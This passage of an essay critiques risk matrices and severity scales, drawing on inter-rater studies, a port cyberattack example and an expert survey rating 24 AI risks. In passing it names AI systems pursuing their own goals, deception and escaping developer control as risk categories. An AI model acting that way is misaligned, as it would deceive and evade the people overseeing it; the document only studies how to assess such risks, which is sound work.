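But alpha can make agreement look worse than it is. If nearly everyone gives nearly every risk the same rating, the disagreement expected by chance is small, so a few exceptions are enough to produce a low alpha. This seems to have happened with severity, where alpha was between 0.25 and 0.5 even though more than 80% of the ratings for noise, falling objects and physical strain agreed on the two simple matrices. Likelihood had slightly lower alphas, and Carvalho and Melo conclude that the likelihood categories most need clearer definitions.

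Analysts who had worked in occupational safety agreed with one another no more than those who hadn't, and experts in these methods did no better than non-experts. The finding about experts is fairly weak because only 15 took part in the first round and two in the second.

A study at a large European airline, Karanikas and Kaspers's *Do experts agree when assessing risks?*, supports this. Ten accident investigators judged the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for 12 real events, and their agreement was low to moderate. Karanikas and Kaspers also used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots, and concluded that only four of them could reliably serve as experts. Without blaming the staff, they argue that long experience of flying is different from skill in estimating risks, and that airlines should train people to estimate risks.

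The samples were small (ten investigators and 44 analysts), but the results suggest that the National Health Service's requirement of consistent ratings is hard to meet. Small disagreements can also mean large differences in expected loss. If each category covers a factor of five, and one rater places a risk one category higher than another rater does on both axes, their expected losses typically differ by a factor of 25.

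### Rating the risks of AI

Airbag factories and airliners are much better understood than advanced AI. The factory analysts could watch a video of the fabric press and read the noise level, and they knew what injuries such machines cause. People who rate a new AI system usually have less information, so they will probably agree even less. On the other hand, the analysts worked from an online questionnaire that took about half an hour, and a team that has spent months with its own AI system knows far more about it than they could learn about the press in that time.

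The team also has more at stake. Murphy and Matthews (2026), in *Making AI Risk Assessment More Objective*, point out that a high rating can delay an AI system's launch or oblige its developers to pay for more safeguards. They expect teams to rate their risks too low, partly for this reason and partly because people tend to be optimistic. In industrial data, Smith and colleagues found that people tended to rate consequences too high. Both could be right if the direction of the bias depends on how a high rating affects the person who gives it. A safety department has reason to exaggerate risks if it wants a bigger budget, while a product team has reason to understate them to avoid delaying a launch.

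Murphy and Matthews propose replacing direct judgements of likelihood and impact with 64 factors that people can check. To assess how likely a biased decision is, a team would ask whether anyone has tested the system for bias, whether the application is new, how diverse the affected population is, and how often such incidents have happened before. To assess impact, it would ask how many people a biased decision could affect and how hard it would be to put right. Murphy and Matthews cite research which found that breaking a judgement into parts improves accuracy.

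This proposal would make dishonest ratings harder to defend, because an auditor can ask to see the bias test. Some other factors, such as "security incident frequency", can also be checked against records, but "model complexity level" and "remediation difficulty" still call for an opinion. Murphy and Matthews also designed their example list of risks for organisations outside the technology industry that use AI in their work. The question about past incidents is uninformative for a harm that no AI system has yet caused. The proposal would be easy to check in the way Carvalho and Melo checked theirs, by giving several teams the same AI system and measuring whether the 64 factors bring their ratings closer together than a plain matrix does.

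### Is the discussion worth more than the rating?

People who accept all this can still defend the matrix by arguing that its main benefit is bringing engineers, managers and lawyers together, and that what they learn from one another is worth more than the rating they choose. Vatanpour and colleagues make a version of this argument, writing that building a matrix can prompt staff to think about what could go wrong and how well prepared they are. This is their judgement rather than a finding of their study of blood transfusions, and they add that the benefit depends on users treating the ratings with "healthy scepticism".

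*Further thoughts on the utility of risk matrices* (Ball and Watt, 2013) presents evidence against one part of the defence. In a study of hazards in public leisure activities, including travel, Ball and Watt found that different assessors could give the same hazard vastly different ratings. The ratings remained widely scattered even after lengthy reflection and learning. Ball and Watt attribute the disagreement to people's worldviews and beliefs, which they seldom state when they fill in a matrix. If they are right, an hour's meeting is unlikely to resolve the disagreement. When a group does agree, its members may just have deferred to the most senior person.

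But a discussion can be useful even if it doesn't produce agreement. A team might discover a hazard nobody had listed, or learn that a safeguard everyone relied on was switched off last year, and still disagree about whether the risk is a 3 or a 4. Ball and Watt's results don't count against these benefits, although the Process Improvement Institute's complaint about lost brainstorming would.

To test the defence that matrices prompt useful discussion, experimenters would have to compare discussions with and without a matrix. They could plant faults in an AI system and give it to two sets of teams. One set would discuss the system while filling in a matrix, and the other would spend the same time discussing a list of open questions, such as how the system could fail and who would notice. If both sets found the same number of faults, the benefit would come from the discussion rather than the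 matrix.

A more practical weakness of the defence is that the rating goes to people who missed the discussion. Murphy and Matthews note that a second round of subjective judgement comes in when technical teams pass their results to executives. An executive who sees one orange cell can't tell whether ten engineers agreed on it immediately or argued for an hour and settled on the middle. If the discussion is the valuable part, organisations should pass on a record of it. One simple way is for everyone to rate the risks privately first, spend the meeting on the largest disagreements, and then report the spread of ratings and the reasons for it.

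## Severity as a single level or a spread of outcomes

Two raters can also choose different columns because they have different outcomes in mind. When rating a cyberattack on a port, one may picture the port closed for an afternoon and the other for a year. They can disagree this way even if both know the port well, because the same kind of attack can end either way. A risk is a spread of possible outcomes, each with its own probability, so raters who place it in one cell need a rule for choosing one outcome to represent the rest.

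### Three rules for one port

Suppose a port has a 20% chance of a serious cyberattack each year. In 70% of attacks, staff restore the computers within a day, at a cost of £100,000. In 25%, the port closes for a week and loses £4 million. In 4%, it closes for months and loses £200 million. In 1%, the attackers wreck the cranes and the port loses £3 billion. The port's matrix has five severity columns: up to £1 million, £1–10 million, £10–100 million, £100 million to £1 billion, and over £1 billion.

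| Rule | Severity | Column | Matching yearly probability | Probability × severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely outcome | £100,000 | 1 | 14% | £14,000 |
| Mean of all outcomes | £39 million | 3 | 20% | £7.8 million |
| Reasonable worst case | £200 million | 4 | 1% (this bad or worse) | £2 million |

The same attack can therefore go in column 1, 3 or 4. The mean is (0.70 × £0.1 million) + (0.25 × £4 million) + (0.04 × £200 million) + (0.01 × £3,000 million), or about £39 million. It is the only one of the three that gives the right expected loss. But none of the four outcomes costs £39 million, and more than three quarters of the figure comes from the wrecked cranes, whose probability is the hardest to estimate. If that outcome followed 2% of attacks instead of 1%, the mean would rise to about £69 million.

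Each rule suits a different job. A manager deciding how many technicians to keep on call needs the most likely outcome. An insurer setting a premium needs the mean. The reasonable worst case, which Britain's National Risk Register uses, suits emergency planners, who need to know how much cargo they might have to reroute through other ports.

The reasonable worst case works less well for ranking risks. Suppose a storm has a 1% chance each year of doing £200 million of damage and otherwise does none. It would go in the same cell as the cyberattack, although its expected loss is £2 million and the attack's is £7.8 million. The cell leaves out both the frequent small attacks and the rare enormous one.

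"Reasonable" also needs a definition. If it means the loss that one attack in 20 reaches, the figure is £200 million, but at one in 100 it is £3 billion and the attack moves to column 5. The American military's "worst credible" mishap has the same weakness. Two departments that use different thresholds will rank their threats differently even if they agree about every probability.

Raters can also match the wrong probability to the outcome they chose. Someone who pairs the 20% chance of *any* attack with the £200 million closure gets an expected loss of £40 million a year, about five times the true figure. This mistake is easy to make because people usually ask how likely an attack is before they ask how bad it could be.

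### A survey about 24 AI risks

The largest test of these problems for AI comes from a survey that did not place each risk in a single cell of the matrix. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, from toxic content to AI systems that pursue their own goals. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

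The severity scale had five levels: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among the levels according to how likely each was over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" scenario without new AI safeguards, and once for a scenario in which organisations and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Saeri and colleagues chose this format because asking for a single level "collapses experts' uncertainty about outcomes".

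Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030. These are the five with the highest mean severity, along with the number of panellists who claimed expertise in each:

| Risk | Experts | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) |
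| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) |

"Dangerous capabilities" covers AI systems with abilities, such as deception or weapons design, that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or the systems' own aims. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or states that leads them to release unsafe systems.

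The two categories are hardly separate, since a race could lead someone to release a dangerously capable system. An AI-assisted biological weapon would also fit under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The percentages therefore can't be combined as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe, but Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this joint probability, and they warn that catastrophes are likely to be correlated.

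The panel members volunteered for a survey about AI risks, so they may be more worried than their colleagues. They rated only subjects in which they claimed expertise, and about 79% came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which safeguards would work or what they would cost, so the ranking isn't a guide to dividing a budget.

### What an average level hides

A risk that is certain to end at level 3 and a risk with an even chance of ending at level 1 or level 5 both have a mean severity of 3, but hardly anyone would call them equal. If the harm is loss of life, level 3 on the survey's scale means at most 99 deaths and level 5 means more than a million.

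Averaging levels is another example of arithmetic on ordinal labels. The labels for financial loss are a partial exception because the upper limits of the first four levels rise by a factor of 100 each time ($10,000, $1 million, $100 million and $10 billion), so the labels work roughly as logarithms. But averaging logarithms reduces the weight of huge losses. For an even chance of losing $10,000 or $1 trillion, the average of the logarithms corresponds to $100 million, while the average loss is about $500 billion.

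A mean of 3.49 is compatible with very different views of how likely catastrophe (level 5) is. One expert could reach it by putting 51 points on level 3 and 49 on level 4, which rules out catastrophe, and another by putting about 62 points on level 5 and the rest on level 1.

In a milder example from the survey, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean severity, 3.49, but the chance of catastrophe is 21.5% for one and 16.6% for the other. This difference is only suggestive, because the intervals overlap and different groups of experts rated the two risks. More strikingly, the mean rounds to level 3, "substantial", which has a limit of $100 million or 99 casualties. A matrix that showed only this level would omit both estimates of the chance of catastrophe.

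A single severity level would also hide the benefit of safeguards. In the scenario with pragmatic efforts, the mean severity of every risk fell by between 0.36 and 0.53. The mean for dangerous capabilities would then be between 2.96 and 3.13, which still rounds to level 3. Yet the chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and from competitive dynamics it fell from 16.6% to 7%. These estimates are rough, since Saeri and colleagues described the scenario only briefly and different experts may have imagined different policies. But a government's risk register should show a halving of the chance of catastrophe if one occurs.

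The order of the risks also depends on the measure. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity Rankings*, an interactive chart of the results, sorts the risks by their chance of catastrophe unless the user switches to mean severity. False information ranks fifth by mean severity. Governance failure has a lower mean but a higher chance of catastrophe, about 14% compared with 12.8% for false information. AI misalignment, where systems act against human goals, is also outside the top five by mean but has about a 17% chance of catastrophe. *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, from the trade news site PPC Land, also gives about 17% for environmental harm, which only 34 panellists claimed as a field of expertise.

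### Two axes from one distribution

*Severity × Likelihood*, a chart by MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the survey, plots the 24 risks by mean severity on the horizontal axis and the chance of substantial harm or worse on the vertical axis. These axes differ in meaning from those of the continuous plots that avoid the faults of a grid, though the chart looks similar. In the group's worked example, a risk with 20% on level 1, 30% on level 2, 30% on level 3, 15% on level 4 and 5% on level 5 has a mean severity of 2.55 and a 50% chance of at least substantial harm (level 3 or higher).

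Both numbers come from the same five percentages, and one is part of the other. If P(≥k) is the chance of level k or worse, then

mean severity = 1 + P(≥2) + P(≥3) + P(≥4) + P(≥5)

because an outcome at level 4, for instance, counts once for reaching each of levels 2, 3 and 4, on top of the 1 that every outcome gets. For the worked example, this is 1 + 0.80 + 0.50 + 0.20 + 0.05 = 2.55. The vertical axis is P(≥3), one of the four terms that make up the horizontal axis. Points will therefore tend to line up from bottom left to top right, whatever the risks are like.

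This chart can't put a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance in opposite corners, as an ordinary plot of probability and severity does. With a rare disaster, nothing much happens most of the time, so the mean severity is low.

The chart can also give the wrong impression about which risk is more urgent. The caption of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity × Likelihood Scatterplot* describes points further up and to the right as "both more severe and more likely". The risk certain to end at level 3 and the one with an even chance of levels 1 and 5 have the same horizontal position, but the first is at 100% on the vertical axis and the second at 50%. A reader who follows the caption would deal with the risk that can kill 99 people before the one with a 50% chance of killing more than a million.

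A better chart would put the chance of any harm above negligible on one axis and the average severity when such harm occurs on the other. The first risk would then be at 100% and level 3, and the second at 50% and level 5. This would still average labels when several levels are possible, but the two axes would measure different things.

### How far the axes separate the risks

The five highest means range only from 3.44 to 3.49, and all five round to the same level. Saeri and colleagues report that median scores for expected harm cluster around "substantial" across the whole survey. The risks therefore differ little in mean severity, and the experts' ratings take up only a small part of the 1-to-5 scale.

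The chance of catastrophe separates the 24 risks somewhat better, ranging from a little over 5% to 21.5%. But on a grid with the bands of Britain's National Risk Register, where one row covers 5–25%, all 24 would fall in the same catastrophic cell. They would still share that cell after the pragmatic efforts, when the chances range from about 5% to 12%. A minister could not tell from that grid which risk to tackle first.

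The risks may really be about equally large, but the survey's design could also have produced the tie. Many categories are broad enough to include something terrible. The one for weapons and cyberattacks, for example, ranges from a lone person with an ordinary chatbot to a state's autonomous weapons programme. Splitting such a category might reveal large differences, but Saeri and colleagues judged that finer categories would overburden the experts.

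Averaging the experts' estimates may also have hidden differences between them. An average of 21.5% could mean that most experts gave estimates near 21.5%, or that half said 3% and half said 40%. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, and that misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation were among the more divisive subjects. One expert gave governance failure a 40% chance of catastrophe, nearly three times the panel's average.

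The survey's panel put points on both the middle severity levels and the top one. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the experts were uncertain about the size of the harm rather than whether it would occur. The same average could also appear if each expert felt fairly sure but they disagreed with one another. Readers would need the individual answers, not just the average curve, to distinguish between these explanations.

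### Deaths, dollars and elections on one scale

The survey's scale covers ten kinds of harm, including damage to property, discrimination and loss of privacy. Three of them show what each level means:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most slight irregularities |
| 2 Minor | Injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
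| 3 Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4 Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Global democratic collapse |

Each row assigns the same severity to different kinds of harm, and some of the matches are odd. Election interference is on the same level as a loss of $10,000, and an authoritarian takeover is on the same level as a loss of $100 million, although most voters would surely consider the takeover worse.

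The amount of money treated as equivalent to one death changes between severity levels, for no obvious reason. Severe harm (level 4) starts at 100 deaths or $100 million, which is $1 million per death. Catastrophic harm (level 5) starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which is $100,000 per death, a tenth as much.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across kinds of harm, and suggest that authoritarian lock-in might belong closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. They adapted the scale from two existing frameworks and tested it on six experts. They argue that any comparison of such different risks needs judgements like these, and that settling them properly would take a separate survey. That's true, but a comparison between, say, environmental harm and fraud still depends partly on a table of equivalents that nobody has agreed to.

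According to MIT FutureTech, experts had to use the highest severity level when a risk could cause several kinds of harm. A disaster that is severe in one of the ten kinds therefore rates the same as one that is severe in all ten. The rule also raises the estimated probability of catastrophe, because any of the ten kinds can qualify. If each had an independent 1% chance of being catastrophic, the chance that at least one would be is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Harms tend to occur together, so the actual effect is smaller. Even so, a 21.5% chance of catastrophe is not a 21.5% chance of a million deaths, because some experts may have been thinking mainly of financial losses.

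The scale leaves out some harms. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth when all the experts named their three biggest worries, but 20th by severity. This may be partly because none of the ten kinds of harm covers emotional dependence or weakened judgement. The two groups of respondents also differed, since every expert could name a worry but only those with relevant knowledge rated severity. Harm to AI systems had no category either, so Saeri and colleagues left that risk out of their main charts and warned against taking its low ratings to mean that it doesn't matter.

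### The missing $50 billion

A loss of $50 billion fits none of the severity levels, because severe losses stop at $10 billion and catastrophic ones start at $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues created this gap after the pilot test, when they raised the lower limit for catastrophe from $10 billion. Some of the risks were already causing more than $10 billion of damage a year, and the pilot experts thought that figure was too low to count as catastrophic. The researchers decided that a sixth level to fill the gap would make the survey harder to complete without adding enough precision.

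The position of the gap between severity categories matters more than its size, because losses in that range are quite likely for risks such as cybercrime. One panellist asked which category to choose for these losses. Suppose an expert sees a 15% chance of a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion, which falls in the gap, and a 5% chance of a larger one. The estimated chance of catastrophe is 5% if the expert puts losses in the gap in the lower category and 20% if the expert puts them in the higher one.

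Other comments from the panel suggest that people read the scale in different ways. Several give the threshold for catastrophe as $20 billion a year, presumably because that makes $100 billion over five years. One panel member says that cyberattacks involving AI already do far more damage than this. If so, and if damage is added up over five years, catastrophe from cyberattacks is close to certain, yet the panel's average for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%. Many of the others must have disagreed about the damage or pictured a single event instead of a five-year total.

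It was also unclear whether to subtract benefits. One panellist pointed out that if a million software engineers who earn $100,000 each lost a year's work, the $100 billion loss would count as catastrophic, even in a future where people were better off overall. Another asked what to compare the harm with. Some formulas for estimating kidney function make certain patients look healthier than they are, so those patients miss out on transplants. If the alternative is a better test that the same patients couldn't afford, it isn't obvious how many of the deaths from missed transplants to attribute to the formula.

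These ambiguities affect the survey's best-known result, that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues call 10% a reference level for comparing the risks, "not an objective threshold", and warn that small changes to the scale could move some of the risks across it. Elsewhere they are less careful, writing that many frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, though the frameworks they cite were written for American dams. The survey's figure covers both a million deaths and a loss of $100 billion across the whole world economy. Almost everyone would find a 10% chance of the deaths intolerable, but fewer would say the same of the financial loss.

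### A million deaths and everyone

The top level has no upper limit, so it groups an accident that kills a million people with the extinction of humanity. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, making it 8,000 times worse in deaths alone. The severe level covers an even wider range, from 100 deaths to a million, but it has an upper limit. Even the guarantee that logarithmic axes provide does not apply to a level without one.

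If the top severity level has no upper limit, the risk with the smaller expected loss can rank first. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of killing a million people, which is an expected loss of 200,000 deaths. Another has a 1% chance of killing everyone, which is an expected loss of about 80 million deaths. Both count as catastrophes, so the first ranks higher because it is more likely, although its expected loss is 400 times smaller.

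Extinction within five years would have to be very unlikely for merging it with lesser catastrophes to do little harm. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone has an expected loss of 800,000 deaths, four times that of a 20% chance of a million deaths.

The threshold also affects comparisons with other surveys. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments gave much lower chances of an AI catastrophe by 2030, between 0.01% and 0.35%, and that one of them set the threshold at 800 million deaths. The difference comes partly from who was forecasting and partly from what counted as a catastrophe. Quoting the results side by side without the definitions would make experts seem to disagree far more than they do.

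Dividing the top level at 10 million, 100 million and one billion deaths would fix most of this. The survey would be longer, and the answers for the highest levels would be little more than guesses. But experts who put all their points for catastrophe on one level are already guessing about those outcomes, and nobody can see their guesses.

### Keeping the whole distribution

Defenders of probability and severity can reply that most of these problems come from reducing a risk to one cell or one average. The survey avoids this because it has experts divide 100 points among five severity levels, which still uses both factors, since the points given to each level are its probability. Kaplan and Garrick's set of scenarios has the same structure, and so does their risk curve, which adds up the probabilities from the worst outcome down.

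The port's curve for the cyberattack gives a 20% chance each year of losing at least £100,000, a 6% chance of at least £4 million, a 1% chance of at least £200 million and a 0.2% chance of £3 billion. The storm has a 1% chance of reaching each of the first three amounts and no chance of reaching the fourth. The cyberattack is at least as likely as the storm to reach every amount, so it is the bigger risk for anyone who prefers smaller losses to larger ones. The port can therefore rank the two risks without choosing between the mean and the worst case, whereas a matrix based on reasonable worst cases would have rated the two risks equally.

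When two curves cross, the ranking depends on a value judgement. For example, one risk may be certain to end at level 3, while another has an even chance of ending at level 1 or level 5. The first is more likely to reach levels 2 and 3, and the second is more likely to reach levels 4 and 5. To rank them, someone has to say how much worse a million deaths is than 99. Averaging the levels also involves this judgement, but it uses the level numbers 5 and 3, which nobody chose to measure how much worse one outcome is than the other.

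Rating severity as a distribution answers the objection to the single cell and shows that the two-factor definition never required one. But it doesn't fix the severity scale, which still has no level for a $50 billion loss and doesn't distinguish a million deaths from extinction. The distribution also relies on the scale's equivalences between lives, money and elections. Experts could avoid these by giving a separate distribution for each of the ten kinds of harm, but rating all 24 risks in both scenarios would then take 2,400 numbers instead of 240.

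People also tend to turn a distribution back into a single number. The heatmap described on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Severity & Concern* page shows how the probability for each risk is spread over the five levels, but it also has a column headed "Avg", which busy readers will probably look at first. The survey's website, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, opens with the 18 risks at or above the 10% line, which reduces each distribution to a yes or a no.

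Organisations that prefer bands can keep using them. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), who adapt a risk assessment method from nuclear power and aerospace to AI, still have assessors estimate likelihood and severity in bands. Assessors can choose a band for each way a risk could end, instead of one for the risk as a whole. They should estimate the chance of each severity *or worse*, as Taggart and Wilke do with rainfall, because otherwise dividing a risk into more outcomes makes each one look less likely.

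A small agency that can't collect full distributions could ask for two numbers per risk, the chance of at least substantial harm and the chance of catastrophe. These are 100% and 0% for a risk certain to end at level 3, and 50% and 50% for a risk equally likely to end at level 1 or level 5.

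## Probability without a record of past events

Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from a long record of past fires, but no such record exists for an AI system escaping its developer's control. Critics therefore argue that any probability given for that harm is made up. This objection applies whether an agency asks for one probability per risk or several.

### Frequency and degree of belief

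Whether the critics are right depends on what "probability" means. Goerlandt and Reniers distinguish two meanings. A frequency is the share of trials in which something happens if the trials are repeated endlessly. A degree of belief is how strongly a particular person expects an event, given what they know. Goerlandt and Reniers compare this with drawing a ball from an urn. Someone who gives a cyberattack a probability of 1% expects it as strongly as they would expect to draw the only red ball from an urn of a hundred.

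The likelihood in a risk matrix has to be a degree of belief. *Risk assessments*, a page of the UK Cabinet Office's National Risk Register, defines likelihood as the chance that the reasonable worst case happens at least once in the assessment period. That period will happen only once, so there is no series of trials to count. Past frequencies are still good evidence. If a river has flooded in four of the past hundred years, 4% is a sensible first estimate of the chance of a flood next year, but an engineer who knows that a new dam has just opened upstream should give a lower figure.

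A probability can express a degree of belief, so people can assign one to a harm that has never happened. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven makes this point in the slides *Representing and expressing uncertainties and risk in a scientific context*, and adds that the strength of the knowledge behind the number has to be shown too. The critics would be right that an unprecedented harm has no probability if probability meant frequency. Their objection is still a good one when applied to the evidence behind a probability, since people can also state a probability for something they know nothing about.

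How unprecedented a harm is also depends on how broadly someone describes it. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), from the UK government, gives a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen a 5–25% chance within five years. That event has many precedents if it is described simply as a pandemic. The government classes AI's evolving impact as a "chronic" risk, like climate change, and assesses it by a separate method, so AI has no likelihood category of its own.

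### Test results as a substitute

AI developers have plenty of data on frequency, but it comes from tests. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 sets of safety tests for AI models. They found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on the share of tests a model passes or fails, and criticised test designers for presenting these shares as probabilities of unsafe behaviour. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish between levels of severity, so most don't provide a usable figure for either axis of a matrix.

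A failure rate depends on which questions the testers chose to ask. To get closer to real use, Yu and colleagues multiply it by how often people make that kind of request:

estimated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8% of test requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity, so its failure rates were 2.2% and 4.9%. But only about 5 in 10,000 real requests concern self-harm, compared with 14 in 10,000 for hate and toxicity. The estimated frequency of failures in use is therefore 0.022 × 0.0005 = 0.000011 for self-harm, or about 1 request in 90,000, and 0.049 × 0.0014 = 0.000069 for hate and toxicity. The rate for hate and toxicity was about twice the rate for self-harm in the tests, but is about six times as high in estimated use.

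This is an improvement, although it still counts bad answers rather than the people they hurt. It also works only for requests common enough to count. For a harm that has never happened, nobody can look up how often the circumstances that would cause it arise.

### When the honest range is 0.1% to 10%

When there is no record of past events, analysts ask experts to estimate the probability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) accepts that this may be necessary for rare and severe AI harms, but says that researchers have hardly explored the method's limits in this field. For risks such as loss of control, there are no relevant historical data to check the experts' estimates against.

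The experts' answers can differ greatly. The Delphi survey produced far higher probabilities of an AI catastrophe than earlier forecasting tournaments did, partly because the definitions differed, but even the tournament figures differ from one another by a factor of 35.

The absence of disasters so far is weak evidence about their probability. A decade without one is likely whether the yearly chance is 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The same problem arises with a chemical plant that has run for twenty years without an explosion.

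Suppose a rater concludes that the chance of some AI catastrophe in the next five years is between 0.1% and 10%. The National Risk Register's five likelihood categories are below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. The rater's range overlaps the first four categories and rules out only the top one.

Picking the middle of the range doesn't settle the category, because a committee could defend several midpoints. Halfway between 0.1% and 10% is 5.05%, which belongs in the fourth category. On a logarithmic scale the midpoint is 1%, on the border between the second and third. A rater who thinks 0.1%, 1% and 10% are equally good estimates could average them to get 3.7%, which belongs in the third.

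The average of 3.7% is a legitimate degree of belief, and the rater could use it to place a bet. But a flood with a 3.7% chance, based on a century of measurements, would go in the same row of the matrix. The flood estimate will probably be about the same next year, whereas the AI estimate could change tenfold after one good experiment. Analysts call situations like the AI one deep uncertainty, meaning they don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them.

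Analysts who cannot justify a single probability can report a range. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) discuss interval probabilities, which have a lower and an upper limit, among the alternatives for rare catastrophes. According to Ziosi and colleagues, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lets developers present a matrix with a range of percentages on one axis and a range of damage in euros on the other. They add that the code gives little guidance on how to keep such a result readable while still showing the uncertainty.

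### Strength of knowledge

Aven proposes keeping the probability and reporting separately how good the evidence for it is. Aven (2010) calls probability "just a tool" for expressing uncertainty, and warns that an analysis which reports only probabilities can hide poor understanding or bad assumptions. *Improving risk characterisations in practical situations by highlighting knowledge aspects* (Aven, 2017) applies the idea to risk matrices, adding judgements about strength of knowledge, a ranking of the assumptions, and attention to possible surprises.

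The usual criteria come from a scheme that Flage and Aven published in 2009. Knowledge is strong if *all* of these conditions hold:

- The assumptions are very reasonable.
- There are plenty of reliable data.
- Experts broadly agree.
- Analysts understand the phenomenon well and have accurate models of it.

Knowledge is weak if *one or more* of the opposite conditions hold, such as missing data or disagreement among experts. Anything in between is moderate. The flood would get "3.7%, strong" and the AI catastrophe "3.7%, weak", so a minister could see at once that the two numbers should be treated differently.

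Goerlandt and Reniers found a flaw in the wording of Flage and Aven's scheme. If each of the four kinds of evidence is either good or poor, there are 16 combinations, and 14 of them are mixed. A mixed case meets at least one condition for weak knowledge, but it also lies between the two extremes, so one assessor could call it weak and another moderate. After Flage and Aven clarified the scheme, Goerlandt and Reniers (2017), in *Evidence assessment schemes for semi-quantitative risk analyses*, agreed that the new version gives a single answer but objected that the overall rating is now as low as the weakest part. If an analyst has strong data, assumptions and expert judgement but no model, the rating is "strong", and adding a crude model lowers it to "weak".

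The weakest-part rule has a bigger drawback for AI. Each of the four kinds of evidence can be strong, moderate or weak, and about four fifths of the 81 possible combinations come out as weak overall. Almost every unprecedented AI harm will be rated weak because it lacks data, so the overall rating separates AI risks from floods but not from each other. Reporting the four ratings individually, as Goerlandt and Reniers prefer, would better distinguish between AI risks. For example, AI-assisted fraud and loss of control might both have weak expert agreement, but there is at least some data on fraud.

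Some analysts use the knowledge rating in a way that defeats its purpose. Goerlandt and Reniers quote a 2013 procedure that moves a risk up one category when knowledge is moderate or weak. Caution is reasonable when evidence is poor, but if all AI risks move up one category, their order stays the same, and readers can no longer tell a well-supported high rating from a poorly supported lower one that was raised.

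Thekdi and Aven (2025), in *Evaluating risk analyst views on uncertainty and knowledge aspects*, asked risk analysts to judge different ways of describing a risk, including how informative and trustworthy they were. The analysts judged descriptions most appropriate when they included uncertainty and strength of knowledge as well as probabilities. This is evidence of what specialists prefer to read, but not yet of whether the extra information changes their decisions.

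### Drawing the uncertainty

A continuous plot can show this information next to the dot. Goerlandt and Reniers reviewed the main ways of doing so:

| Method | What it shows | Main weaknesses they found |
|---|---|---|
| Family of risk curves | Several curves, one for each level of confidence | Uses probabilities of probabilities, which are hard to interpret, and hides poor data |
| Uncertainty box | A rectangle around each estimate | Unclear what the edges mean, and hides poor data |
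| Bubble diagram | A bubble whose size shows how uncertain the evidence is | Shows only the average consequence, not the range |
| Prediction interval with strength of evidence | A line covering, say, 90% of the likely consequences, plus a mark for the evidence | Gives no range for the probability |

They prefer the last of these but think it can be improved. Their first design replaces the line with a box plot, which shows the median, quartiles and extremes, and adds a small traffic light for each kind of evidence: data, models, judgements and assumptions. Their second puts a coloured star in the middle of each bubble to show how much the result would change if a key assumption were false.

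The separate lights let decision makers weigh the evidence themselves, which matters because people differ in whether they trust models or experts more. But the fullest version rates the evidence for probability and for consequences separately, so it needs up to eight lights per risk, or up to 192 for a chart of the 24 AI risks in the Delphi survey. Members of the public struggled with a matrix that showed one or two risks, so this diagram is probably for analysts.

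For AI, the box or line for *probability* also needs an explanation. If a probability is a person's degree of belief, it's odd to say that the person is 90% sure it lies between 0.1% and 10%. Kaplan and Garrick's family of curves avoids this by treating the uncertain quantity as a frequency, but an event that can happen only once doesn't have a frequency in any ordinary sense. The simplest solution is to make the box show the spread of answers from a panel of experts. Readers can understand that half of the experts gave answers between two figures without taking a position on the philosophy of probability.

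### Attackers who respond

Even a good estimate can become wrong because someone acts on it. Suppose hackers attack a bank once a year. They go through its website in four years out of five and through a supplier's software in the other, and attacks by either route succeed 5% of the time. The bank then improves its website so that attacks through it succeed only 0.5% of the time. If the hackers don't change their habits, the yearly chance of a successful attack falls to (0.8 × 0.5%) + (0.2 × 5%) = 1.4%. If they switch entirely to the supplier's software, it stays at 5%.

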